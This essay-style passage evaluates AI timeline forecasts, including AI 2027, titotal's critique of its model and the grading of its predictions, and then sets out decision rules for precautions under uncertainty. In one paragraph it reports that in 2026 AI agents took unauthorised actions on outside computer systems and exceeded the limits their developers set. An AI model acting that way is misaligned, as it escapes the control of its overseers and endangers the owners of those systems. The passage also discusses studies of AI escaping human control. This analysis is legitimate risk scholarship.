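A computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the model's code and found several faults. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) explains that the shrinking doubling times never add up to more than 45 months, so the superexponential curve reaches tasks of infinite length within that time, whatever the starting point. Another reader tested this by changing the starting length from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which should have added 36 doublings. The median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in 2026.

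The choice of 10% greatly affected the result, but the forecasters gave little reason for it and did not let it vary. Even the supposedly steady curve accelerated once the model added faster research. Running the model backwards implied that AI research in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic himself had estimated that AI tools made it only 3% to 30% faster. The group described the RE-Bench trend at length, but the calculation used the forecasters' own estimates instead. A graph that Kokotajlo and Alexander shared to support the forecast did not come from the model.

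Lifland and Kokotajlo apologised for the graph, agreed to correct several errors, and paid titotal $500. The AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the scenario, later reported that fixing the error titotal had found in the research speed-up delayed the median date by about nine months. Together, all the corrections to the simpler model, including some from another critic, moved the median on Lifland's estimates from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

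The group still defended the accelerating curve. It argued that an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have no upper limit on this measure, so growth must accelerate at some point for such an AI to arrive in a finite time. It also argued that an AI able to manage a thousand-year project would need few new skills to manage a two-thousand-year one. titotal asked what could make an AI suddenly reliable on much longer tasks within a few weeks, when computing power and data would hardly have changed. The group's arguments give some reason to expect faster growth eventually, but they do not show when it would begin or why each doubling should take exactly 10% less time.

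titotal then drew six curves, each of which someone could defend as fitting the past data. They put the arrival of superhuman coders anywhere from 2026 to never. The group agreed that many curves fitted, but argued that people have to make decisions that depend on the date, such as whether to spend years at law school, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. titotal recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. But *The practical value of flawed models* replies that anyone so uncertain should give AGI within our lifetimes more than a negligible chance, and that most people are doing nothing about it. Mowshowitz also thought that titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data.

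The critique seriously weakens the case for 2027, because a few months of checking moved the median by more than two years. It is a much weaker argument against preparing for early arrival, because the chance of that was still about 30% in the corrected model, and titotal offered no lower figure.

### Grading the first year

*AI 2027* contained figures that could soon be checked, and AI Futures Project, the group that produced it, graded them itself. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the group reported that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. It revised that figure upwards in July 2026.

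| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software | 85% by mid-2025, from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top American company over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The 65% depends on how the group combined its measures. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, where growth was mostly on pace, so the group averaged by category to keep those seven from dominating the result. A simple average of the fifteen would have given 75%, and their median was 84%. The lowest mark came from the group's estimate of how much AI was speeding up AI research. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the authors explained that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate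 of the speed-up at the start of 2025. When they wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published a trial in which programmers took longer to finish tasks with AI tools than without them. In the same reply, the author put revenue even further ahead of the scenario than it had been at the time of the grading.

If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, what the scenario expected in the 21 months between publication and the start of 2027 would take 32 months. The rapid growth it placed in 2027 would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it adjusted the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

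The group also thought most of the qualitative predictions seemed on course, including the prediction that coding agents would be useful but unreliable. Some of the predictions were easy to get right. The AI Futures Project admits that its description of how companies train models was already true at publication. A reader complained that the scenario said companies would update their models "frequently" without defining the word, so nobody could mark the claim wrong.

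More important, 2025 was the easiest part of the scenario to forecast, because it mostly required extending trends that were already visible. The events of 2027 depend on AI taking over AI research and then improving itself very quickly. Accuracy in the early chapters is therefore only weak evidence for the later ones.

METR's measure gives a further check. It rose from 15 minutes, for a model released in February 2025, to 3 hours 6 minutes, for a model released about 14 months later and added by METR in May 2026. That is an increase of 3.6 doublings. The superexponential curve, without any research speed-up, would have taken 14 months to rise that far, and steady doubling every 4.5 months would have taken 16. This two-month difference is too small to show which curve is right, particularly since METR changed its set of tasks in between. But two of titotal's six curves, in which AI could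 complete tasks lasting a month and a half by mid-2026, were clearly too fast.

Progress would now have to accelerate sharply to keep up with the scenario. According to the February grading, a central path at *AI 2027*'s speed reaches tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Getting there from 3 hours in May would take more than five doublings in under eight months. Long tasks are also harder to test, according to the same grading, so the measure may understate what the newest models can do.

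The group's timelines lengthened during 2025. When they began writing, Kokotajlo's median was close to the scenario's timeline. By February 2026 he expected full automation of coding in 2029, and Lifland expected it in the early 2030s. They did not withdraw the scenario, because they had offered it as one future to prepare for, which did not have to remain the most likely one.

*My AI Predictions for 2027* makes the rival forecast that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be improving itself in any meaningful way. Readers will be able to check this soon, though they may disagree about what counts as "scary" or "meaningful".

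### AI as a normal technology

In the same month as *AI 2027*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a rival essay, "AI as Normal Technology". They compared AI with electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they did not mean unimportant. They distinguished inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to change how they work, and argued that this last step takes decades however fast the laboratories move. Factories gained little from electric motors for about forty years, until owners redesigned the buildings and the work around them. They expected medicine and other fields where mistakes injure people to change especially slowly.

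Narayanan and Kapoor also rejected the idea that high intelligence leads to overwhelming power. They expected people to keep control by familiar means, such as auditing AI systems and limiting what they are allowed to do. If they are right, a company could build a superhuman coder without the rest of the scenario happening.

Their account is harder to score than *AI 2027* because it contains few dates. One of its clearer predictions is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections. The superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect that in 2028 AI will pass a benchmark based on their own accuracy. If it does, the prediction will look doubtful, though the benchmark covers more than politics.

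Some events of 2025 supported Narayanan and Kapoor. METR's trial suggested that an impressive tool can fail to save time in real work, and few people regularly used the agents meant to act as personal assistants. The sales figures are less favourable to them. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than even *AI 2027* had forecast, and by September 2025 Anthropic's programming agent was earning more than $500 million a year, after its use grew more than tenfold in three months.

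Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that programming is an unusually easy case, because programmers can install a tool themselves and test its output. That is reasonable for the economy as a whole, but the forecast in *AI 2027* depends on AI companies automating their own research, not on hospitals or law firms changing first. AI companies have the most skill and the strongest motive to automate that research.

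Test scores alone cannot settle this dispute. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people can expect the same scores and still disagree about when human-level AI will arrive, because they interpret the scores differently. Authors from both sides published a joint article in November 2025 and agreed on more than the forecasts' titles suggest. They accepted that AI was still a normal technology but would stop being one if the kind of AI described in the scenario came into use in 2027.

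### Older assumptions in new forecasts

Some critics think such disputes have less to do with AI than with beliefs about history. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the participants into "transformationalists", who think AGI is coming and will change society profoundly, and "skeptics". They trace the disagreement to different views on whether intelligence needs a biological body, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what shape technological progress takes.

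Fisher and Severini's best example is the American historian Henry Adams. In the 1900s he extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction to a general law of acceleration, which he extended to human thought. He expected progress to approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge declared a technological "singularity" inevitable, while admitting that nobody could yet predict the process that would cause it. Fisher and Severini also observe that believing AGI is coming can hasten its arrival, because it gives people a reason to try to build it first.

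Adams's curve resembles the one in the *AI 2027* model, which also reaches infinity within a few years. This resemblance is a reason to demand evidence for the shape of such a curve, but it does not show that today's trends will fail. A single old extrapolation, chosen because it failed, cannot show how often extrapolations fail. Fisher and Severini also go too far when they describe the dispute as philosophical rather than factual. The shape of the curve in *AI 2027* was largely a matter of judgement, but errors in the code also moved the forecast date, and titotal found them by reading the code.

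Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed the academic literature on whether AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. They searched two large databases in September 2024 and found 233 entries. Removing duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria left 81 peer-reviewed papers, each read by at least two of the three researchers. Many papers moved from present AI to a loosely defined AGI, and a considerable number gave it consciousness or a will of its own without showing how a machine could acquire them. Calculated probabilities were common. Almost none of the papers discussed the chips, money, electricity and politics on which AI development depends.

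They conclude that the catastrophes in these papers are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise. This goes further than their evidence, because a danger can be real even if most papers about it argue badly. They also report broad tendencies without counting how many papers show each one. They acknowledge that the databases leave out part of the field. Their search also predates *AI 2027*, which is not an academic paper.

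Both forecasts meet one of the demands made by Bareis and colleagues better than the papers that group reviewed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave one estimate for chips and electricity together and others for regulation and war, and *AI 2027* includes computing power, company revenue and rivalry with China. Bareis and colleagues also warn that numbers make speculation seem objective, and many readers of *AI 2027* probably did trust it more because of its graphs. But publishing the numbers and code let titotal find the mistakes, which would have been much harder with a story alone.

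In 2026 AI developers disclosed that their agents had taken unauthorised actions on outside computer systems, a danger researchers had long discussed as hypothetical. The disclosures show that agents can exceed the limits set for them and that developers' safeguards can fail. They do not show that AI systems have lasting aims of their own, that people could not stop them, or that superintelligence will arrive by any particular date. An agent might break into a computer merely to finish its task, which would be dangerous even if the agent had no wish for power. Narayanan and Kapoor can treat such cases as familiar security failures, but they can no longer assume that developers will keep their agents within bounds.

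## Choosing precautions when forecasts are unreliable

Forecasters may argue about AI for years, but governments and companies have to choose precautions in the meantime. They can often do so without an accurate forecast, because they only need to know whether a danger is likely enough to justify guarding against it.

### The cost of a precaution and the size of the loss

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, which otherwise has probability p. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the cost is C whatever happens. The precaution is worth taking when:

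p × L > C, or p > C ÷ L

A flood wall that costs £2 million and would prevent £50 million of damage is worth building if the chance of such a flood during the wall's life exceeds 4%. If one engineer estimates that chance at 10% and another at 40%, they need not settle their disagreement, because both estimates are above the threshold. They would need to settle it if their estimates were 1% and 10%, since the threshold lies between them. Rabi applied the same reasoning when he told Fermi that 10% was not remote if people might die of it.

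Being cautious in a forecast differs from being cautious in a decision. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* quotes an example that Eliezer Yudkowsky gave in 2001. A cautious accountant planning a toll bridge assumes that half the expected number of drivers will pay to cross it. A cautious engineer assumes that ten times the expected number will cross, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. A commenter raised the common objection that some fears about AI are like worrying that the bridge will make its traffic go a million times faster. The objection is fair to the extent that stronger bridges cost more, so the engineer also needs to limit the loads she plans for.

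The simple rule assumes that the precaution works completely and does no harm. If it removes only a share r of the risk and causes expected harm H of its own, the threshold becomes:

p > (C + H) ÷ (r × L)

If the wall would stop only half the floods, the threshold rises from 4% to 8%. If it would also push water into a village and cause an expected £1 million of damage there, the threshold rises to 12%. The officials who ordered swine flu vaccinations in 1976 faced a similar decision because the vaccine could cause injuries whether or not the epidemic came.

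Often nobody knows the probability of a disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares warnings about AI with those of the engineers who opposed the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. The engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on either, and people who manage risks commonly have to use imprecise and disputed expert judgements. People who refuse to estimate the probability still have to choose whether to take precautions. A town that builds no wall because the probability is unknown has the same protection as a town that builds none because it is sure the probability is too low to justify one.

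A very large L causes a different problem. If a precaution costs £1 billion and someone claims that it would prevent a loss of £1,000 trillion, the threshold is one in a million. If they make the imagined loss a thousand times larger, the threshold falls to one in a billion. Anyone could justify any expense this way by describing a sufficiently terrible disaster. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after an imaginary unarmed mugger who promises his victim an astronomical reward. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the objection hardly applies to AI, where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. Even the median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave a probability of 0.4%. But the objection is serious when a danger seems to have a probability of one in a billion, and it is doubtful that anyone can know a probability that small.

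### When the safety argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a tiny risk has calculated it on the assumption that her argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The expert's report gives only P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true. A reader also has to judge how likely the argument is to be flawed, and how likely the catastrophe would be if it were.

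Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. Then:

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001, or about 0.000001

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so lowering the report's estimate further would hardly change the total.

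The chance that the report contains a flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all were checked as closely as those in the leading journals. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though mistakes can kill. An argument can also fail because its model leaves something out. In 1954 American physicists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but it reached 15 million because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The underlying theory may also be incomplete, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it.

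Doubting an argument that puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion raises the estimated risk, because almost any other probability is higher. If the argument instead concluded that the disaster was 99.9999% certain, doubting it would lower the estimate.

Ord and colleagues applied the formula to particle colliders, which some people feared might destroy the earth. An American collider had begun operating in 2000 after physicists put the risk from one kind of matter at less than two in a billion a year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

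The safety argument for that collider turned out to have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the earth. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because even if such disasters were common, anyone able to consider the question would be living on a planet that had escaped them. They corrected for this effect and put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

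To work out what risk from the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva would be acceptable, Ord and colleagues supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths. The world then had about 6.5 billion people, so the chance of destroying the earth had to be below 1,000 ÷ 6.5 billion, or about one in 6.5 million. If there was one chance in 10,000 that the safety argument was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They saw no good reason to assume that it was, and concluded that the safety assessment should not end with the existing report.

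The weak point in this reasoning is the probability of disaster given a flaw, which they admit is the hardest part to estimate. A flawed argument for safety doesn't make a machine dangerous. In the American case, correcting the flaw lowered the limit on the risk by a factor of about 2,000, though partly by using other evidence. One case cannot establish a general rate, but it shows that the chance of a flaw and the chance of disaster given a flaw can be very different.

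Physicists can also reduce the risk of error by giving several arguments. The 2008 analysis of black holes at the Geneva collider argued that any black hole would evaporate at once. If that were wrong, the black hole should lose its electric charge only under conditions that also imply evaporation. If that were wrong too, cosmic rays would already have made such black holes inside dense stars, and any able to consume the earth quickly would have destroyed those stars. Each argument covers some of the ways the others could fail, though all three depend on physics and could share an error.

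*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the two physicists behind that analysis, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. Such a figure makes sense only if we assume the argument is sound, because nobody could be that sure of having made no mistake.

### Whether the collider deserved discussion

Nordmann holds that the black hole remains implausible however much is at stake, and that it does not deserve sustained discussion. Crease (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, similarly complains that people who cite unknown dangers as a reason to close colliders do science a disservice. Ord and his colleagues think the stakes make even a very small chance worth examining.

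The two positions are closer than they look, because Ord and colleagues also have to judge plausibility to decide which risks need a calculation. A critic might say that under the formula nobody could safely drop a pencil, because no argument that it is harmless is perfect. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two imagined risks cancel out.

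Hopster's *Future value change* offers a test for whether a possibility is realistic, although it concerns changing moral values, not colliders. The possibility needs some positive support, such as a known mechanism or a historical precedent, and it is not enough that nobody has ruled it out. The possibility of a collider producing a dangerous black hole had partial support. Some theories allowed small black holes to form there, but physicists who worked on those theories expected the black holes to evaporate immediately. That was enough reason for a few physicists to investigate, but not to close the collider.

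Nordmann's position is sound advice to the public after the investigation, but it does not justify skipping the investigation. People can call the probability low with some confidence largely because physicists took the scenario seriously enough to work through it, as Konopinski's group had done in LA-602 with the possibility of igniting the atmosphere.

Ord and his colleagues have the opposite difficulty of knowing when to stop checking. Some doubt always remains, and multiplying the remaining chance of disaster by the world's population can give a large expected loss. If that chance is one in a trillion, the expected loss among 6.5 billion people is less than a hundredth of a life, which would hardly justify another review. But Ord and his colleagues suggest also counting all the people who might live in future, which could make the expected loss far greater. It is better to stop when another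 independent check seems unlikely to find anything, which is again partly a judgement of plausibility.

### Too early to know, too late to change

The timing of a precaution matters as well as its cost. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in which people can easily change a technology while it is new but cannot yet tell what harm it will do. By the time they can see the harm, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Manufacturers could have replaced CFCs cheaply in the 1930s had they known that the chemicals damage the ozone layer, but by 1974 several industries depended on them.

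Nordmann, in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, objects to treating the dilemma as a problem that experts can solve by finding the right moment to intervene. He thinks this assumes a control over history that nobody has. The criticism is fair against anyone who claims to know the right moment, but Collingridge's advice did not depend on finding it. He wanted people to choose technologies they could still correct later, and to keep alternatives available. A government can do this by issuing licences that expire, or by allowing ten plants before it allows a thousand. This precaution also has a drawback, because going slowly gives up some of the benefits.

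Nordmann adds that people can prepare for an event without predicting it. Firefighters train for an aircraft crashing into a nuclear power station without forecasting that one will. Such preparation works best for accidents that resemble earlier ones. He also says that speculation can distract people from the present, as when experts on future energy watched the newest inventions and were surprised by fracking, an old idea.

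### Weak and strong precaution

Versions of the precautionary principle differ greatly in what they require. Under the weak version in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, governments should not postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage just because full scientific certainty is lacking. The Wingspread Statement of 1998, which came from a meeting of scientists, lawyers and campaigners in Wisconsin, is stronger. It calls for precautions even when cause and effect are not fully established, and places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. The strongest version would forbid anything that nobody has shown to be safe.

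The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the weak version of the precautionary principle but argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong version forbids every course of action, because precautions create risks too. In 1930, for example, the strong version would have ruled out refrigerators that used CFCs, whose long-term effects nobody knew, and those that used the poisonous gases CFCs replaced. It would also have ruled out doing without refrigerators, since spoiled food makes people ill. Sunstein thinks people find the strong version useful only because they notice some risks and overlook others.

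This objection is convincing against the strongest version, but less so against moving the burden of proof. A manufacturer usually knows its product better than anyone else and can pay for tests, so requiring it to supply evidence may be the cheapest way to get any. The requirement becomes unreasonable when no possible evidence would be enough. The weak version has the opposite fault of leaving open how much to spend. It implies only that p need not be close to 100% for governments to act, while the strongest version sets the threshold at zero. No one has measured how often either version leads to needless rules. The review of 88 alleged false alarms does not provide that rate, because critics of regulation largely chose the cases.

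### Choices that hold up in many futures

When estimates of p vary too widely to be useful, planners can look for a choice that does tolerably well whatever happens. Analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, developed a method for this called robust decision-making. They use a computer to test a plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, find the conditions in which it fails, change the plan to deal with them, and test it again.

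In an invented example, a health ministry can do nothing, spend £2 billion on a vaccine against virus A, or spend £5 billion on a factory that can make a vaccine against any new virus, though more slowly. The table gives each plan's total loss in each future, in billions of pounds, including the cost of the precaution. A plan's "regret" is its loss minus the smallest loss among the three plans in the same future.

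| Plan | Virus A comes | Virus B comes | No epidemic | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 100 | 0 | 88 |
| Stock vaccine A | 12 | 102 | 2 | 67 |
| Build the factory | 35 | 35 | 5 | 23 |

The factory is the best plan in only one of the three futures, but it is not very far from the best in the other two, so a ministry that wanted to avoid large regrets would build it.

Planners still need some idea of the probabilities. The factory costs £5 billion and prevents 70% of a £100 billion loss, so by the earlier formula it beats doing nothing only if the chance of an epidemic exceeds 5 ÷ (0.7 × 100), or about 7%. If all well-informed people put the chance at 1%, building the factory would be a poor use of money despite its low regret. The comparison also depends on which futures the planners include. If they had left out virus B, stocking vaccine A would have looked best.

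### Questions about promises and fears

Planners therefore need a way to decide which futures belong on the list. Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011), in *Assessing Expectations*, accept Nordmann's complaint that ethicists too readily believe what inventors promise, but think checking technical feasibility is not enough. They divide a promise into three claims: the device will work, people will use it as intended, and the result will be good.

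Lucivero and her colleagues' main example is a Dutch chip for testing male fertility at home. It counts sperm cells by detecting the change in electrical resistance as each one passes. A press release promised a less awkward and more reliable test. To check whether the chip would work, Lucivero and her colleagues recommend going to the laboratory, where researchers speak more openly about their difficulties than they do to journalists. There, the researchers said the chip was too inaccurate to replace decisive laboratory tests or to give a dependable result from one measurement.

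The next check is to describe the intended use in detail and show the description to doctors, patients and others who know the setting. According to the press release, the man would test himself at home but learn the result from a gynaecologist. A detailed description would also cover how he would get the chip and how often he would repeat the test. To judge whether the outcome would be good, one has to ask whose values the promise assumes. Engineers might care most about accuracy and doctors about control over the result, while some patients might not want to see a doctor at all.

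Lucivero and colleagues also observe that forecasts usually predict too much change in technology and too little in morals. People who promise a new device tend to assume that everyone will keep today's values. But the contraceptive pill separated sex from having children, which weakened one of the main arguments against homosexuality.

A forecaster can use the same three claims to test fears about a technology, by asking whether it would work, who would use it in the feared way, and who would suffer. But the method is most useful when the forecaster can visit a laboratory and watch engineers at work, which nobody could have done for a molecular assembler in 1990. Lucivero and her colleagues also define a plausible claim as one that a particular audience finds convincing, which is risky when people find a detailed story more convincing than a simple one. They try to correct for this by consulting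 more kinds of people and comparing the claim with the history of similar technologies.

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the relations between science and government, proposed broader questions in "Technologies of Humility" (2003). She thought that governments relied too heavily on methods such as risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis, which can make the unknown look manageable. She wanted them to add methods that deal with four subjects:

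- **Framing:** what people take the problem to be, and what that leaves out.
- **Vulnerability:** who would be hurt most, and why some people would cope worse than others.
- **Distribution:** who would receive the benefits and who would bear the harm.
- **Learning:** how people would find out that they were wrong, and whether they would agree on what the evidence meant.

These questions would have helped the British planners of the 1930s, who treated bombing as a problem of death and panic and gave little thought to homelessness. But a committee could answer all four and still have neither a number nor a decision on whether to spend £5 billion, so the questions are best used to correct the list of losses before anyone does the arithmetic.

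### Scenarios and triggers

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise governments to stop waiting for agreement on when artificial general intelligence will arrive. They recommend preparing for scenarios that are plausible, would have large consequences, and would be hard to handle unprepared.

Sarma and her colleagues take seriously the argument that preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too early, but they also give the case against it. Money spent on a speculative danger is not available for a present one, and badly designed rules can protect large companies from small competitors. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions people never pursued. They therefore favour measures that would be useful whether powerful AI came in 2030 or 2050, such as training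 officials who understand the technology and paying for independent tests of AI systems.

Other measures should wait for evidence, but the right evidence depends on the measure. A government should respond to a dangerous ability when tests reveal it, before the system goes on sale. It can adjust help for workers as jobs disappear, provided it has prepared the funds and programmes in advance. Sarma and colleagues suggest triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing several-week software projects without help, or automating more than half of AI research.

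Elsewhere they warn against letting such triggers automatically set off a particular response. AI has passed many tests that once seemed remarkable, and policy changed little after any single one. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger starts a review without determining its result. But a review is easy to postpone, and people can find reasons to dismiss the latest result. A trigger will be more useful if somebody decides beforehand who must hold the review, by what date, and what will stop in the meantime. The report also concedes that if AI develops as fast as some company leaders expect, many of the preparations will not be ready in time.

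Replacing probabilities with scenarios introduces its own errors, but Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, see value in asking "what if?" without asking how likely the event is. American officials worked through an imagined smallpox attack in a 2001 exercise called Dark Winter and found that hospitals had no capacity for a sudden rush of patients. This lack of capacity would matter in any large epidemic, whether or not terrorists obtained smallpox.

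Planners may fix on the first scenario they see, or think it more likely because it is vivid and detailed. Fear can also make them ignore probability. Montgomery and Nelson cite research finding that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although this was an unlikely way for a war to start. Preparing for such an attack encouraged the government to keep missiles ready to launch at very short notice, which made an accidental war more likely. They also criticise the "one percent doctrine", by which American officials treated a 1% chance of some threats as a certainty. By the C ÷ L rule, this would justify spending up to a hundred times too much.

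Montgomery and Nelson recommend using several scenarios, including dull ones, and changing as little of the present world as possible in each. The last rule limits speculation, but in 1934 it would have excluded Szilard's nuclear chain reaction. A planner could keep one scenario that breaks the rule, as long as she labels it clearly and does not base the whole budget on it.

### A bacterium that eats plastic

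Suppose a company has engineered a bacterium that digests polyethylene, the plastic in shopping bags. It wants to build 300 plants where the bacteria would eat waste in warm tanks. Critics fear that the bacteria will escape and eat buried gas pipes, many of which are also polyethylene. The figures that follow are invented.

The regulator first separates the claims. In the laboratory, the bacterium digests shredded plastic at 50°C in a few weeks, but the company has never tested it on dirty household waste. Plant workers say they would have to open the tanks often to clear blockages, which the company had not mentioned. The feared damage has a partial mechanism, since the enzyme that digests bags could also digest pipes. It also has a rough precedent in the fungi that rot timber. But soil is much colder than the tanks. The scenario deserves study, though nobody has shown that it is likely.

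The company puts the chance of serious damage at one in a million, because its bacterium needs a nutrient that soil does not contain. The regulator's scientists think there is a 5% chance that this argument is flawed, perhaps because a mutation could remove the need for the nutrient. If it is flawed, they give serious damage a 4% chance:

P(damage) = 0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.05, or about 0.2%

Because both their figures are guesses, the scientists also consider a range from 0.02% to 2%. Replacing the damaged pipes would cost £10 billion. The table compares two precautions, a ban and sealed tanks. The cost of the ban is the benefit people would lose, and the cost of the tanks includes £1 million for expected injuries to workers from the heating equipment.

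| Precaution | Cost | Share of risk removed | Worth taking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the plants | £300 million | 100% | 3% |
| Seal the tanks and heat all waste before it leaves | £11 million | 90% | 0.12% |

The ban is too expensive even at the top of the range. Sealing and heating are worth their cost at the central estimate but not at the bottom of the range, so better evidence could change that decision. Scientists can gather some for £200,000 by burying pieces of pipe with the bacteria in closed containers of cold soil for a year, some with the missing nutrient added. Adding the nutrient would show what the bacteria might do if the company's main safety argument failed.

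The regulator also considers what the argument about pipes leaves out. Digesting plastic releases its carbon into the air, and dyes and other additives may end up in the waste water. These harms are less dramatic than a national pipe failure but much more likely. Cheap disposal might also encourage manufacturers to make more plastic. People near the plants would bear most of the smell and pollution, while the whole country would benefit from less waste. Towns with old pipes and little money would find a pipe failure hardest to repair.

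Once cities have closed their landfill sites and come to depend on 300 plants, the regulator would find it very difficult to withdraw permission. It therefore licenses three plants for five years, with sealed tanks and heat treatment, and requires cities to keep their other ways of disposing of waste. If the bacterium can't digest household waste, little money is lost. If it works safely, the country gets most of the benefit a few years late. If it escapes, the regulator has only three plants to search.

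An independent laboratory tests the soil around each plant every month and publishes the results. If it finds living bacteria more than 100 metres away, or any that can grow without the missing nutrient, all three plants must stop taking waste the same day. The regulator then has 30 days to publish a new estimate and decide whether the plants may reopen.
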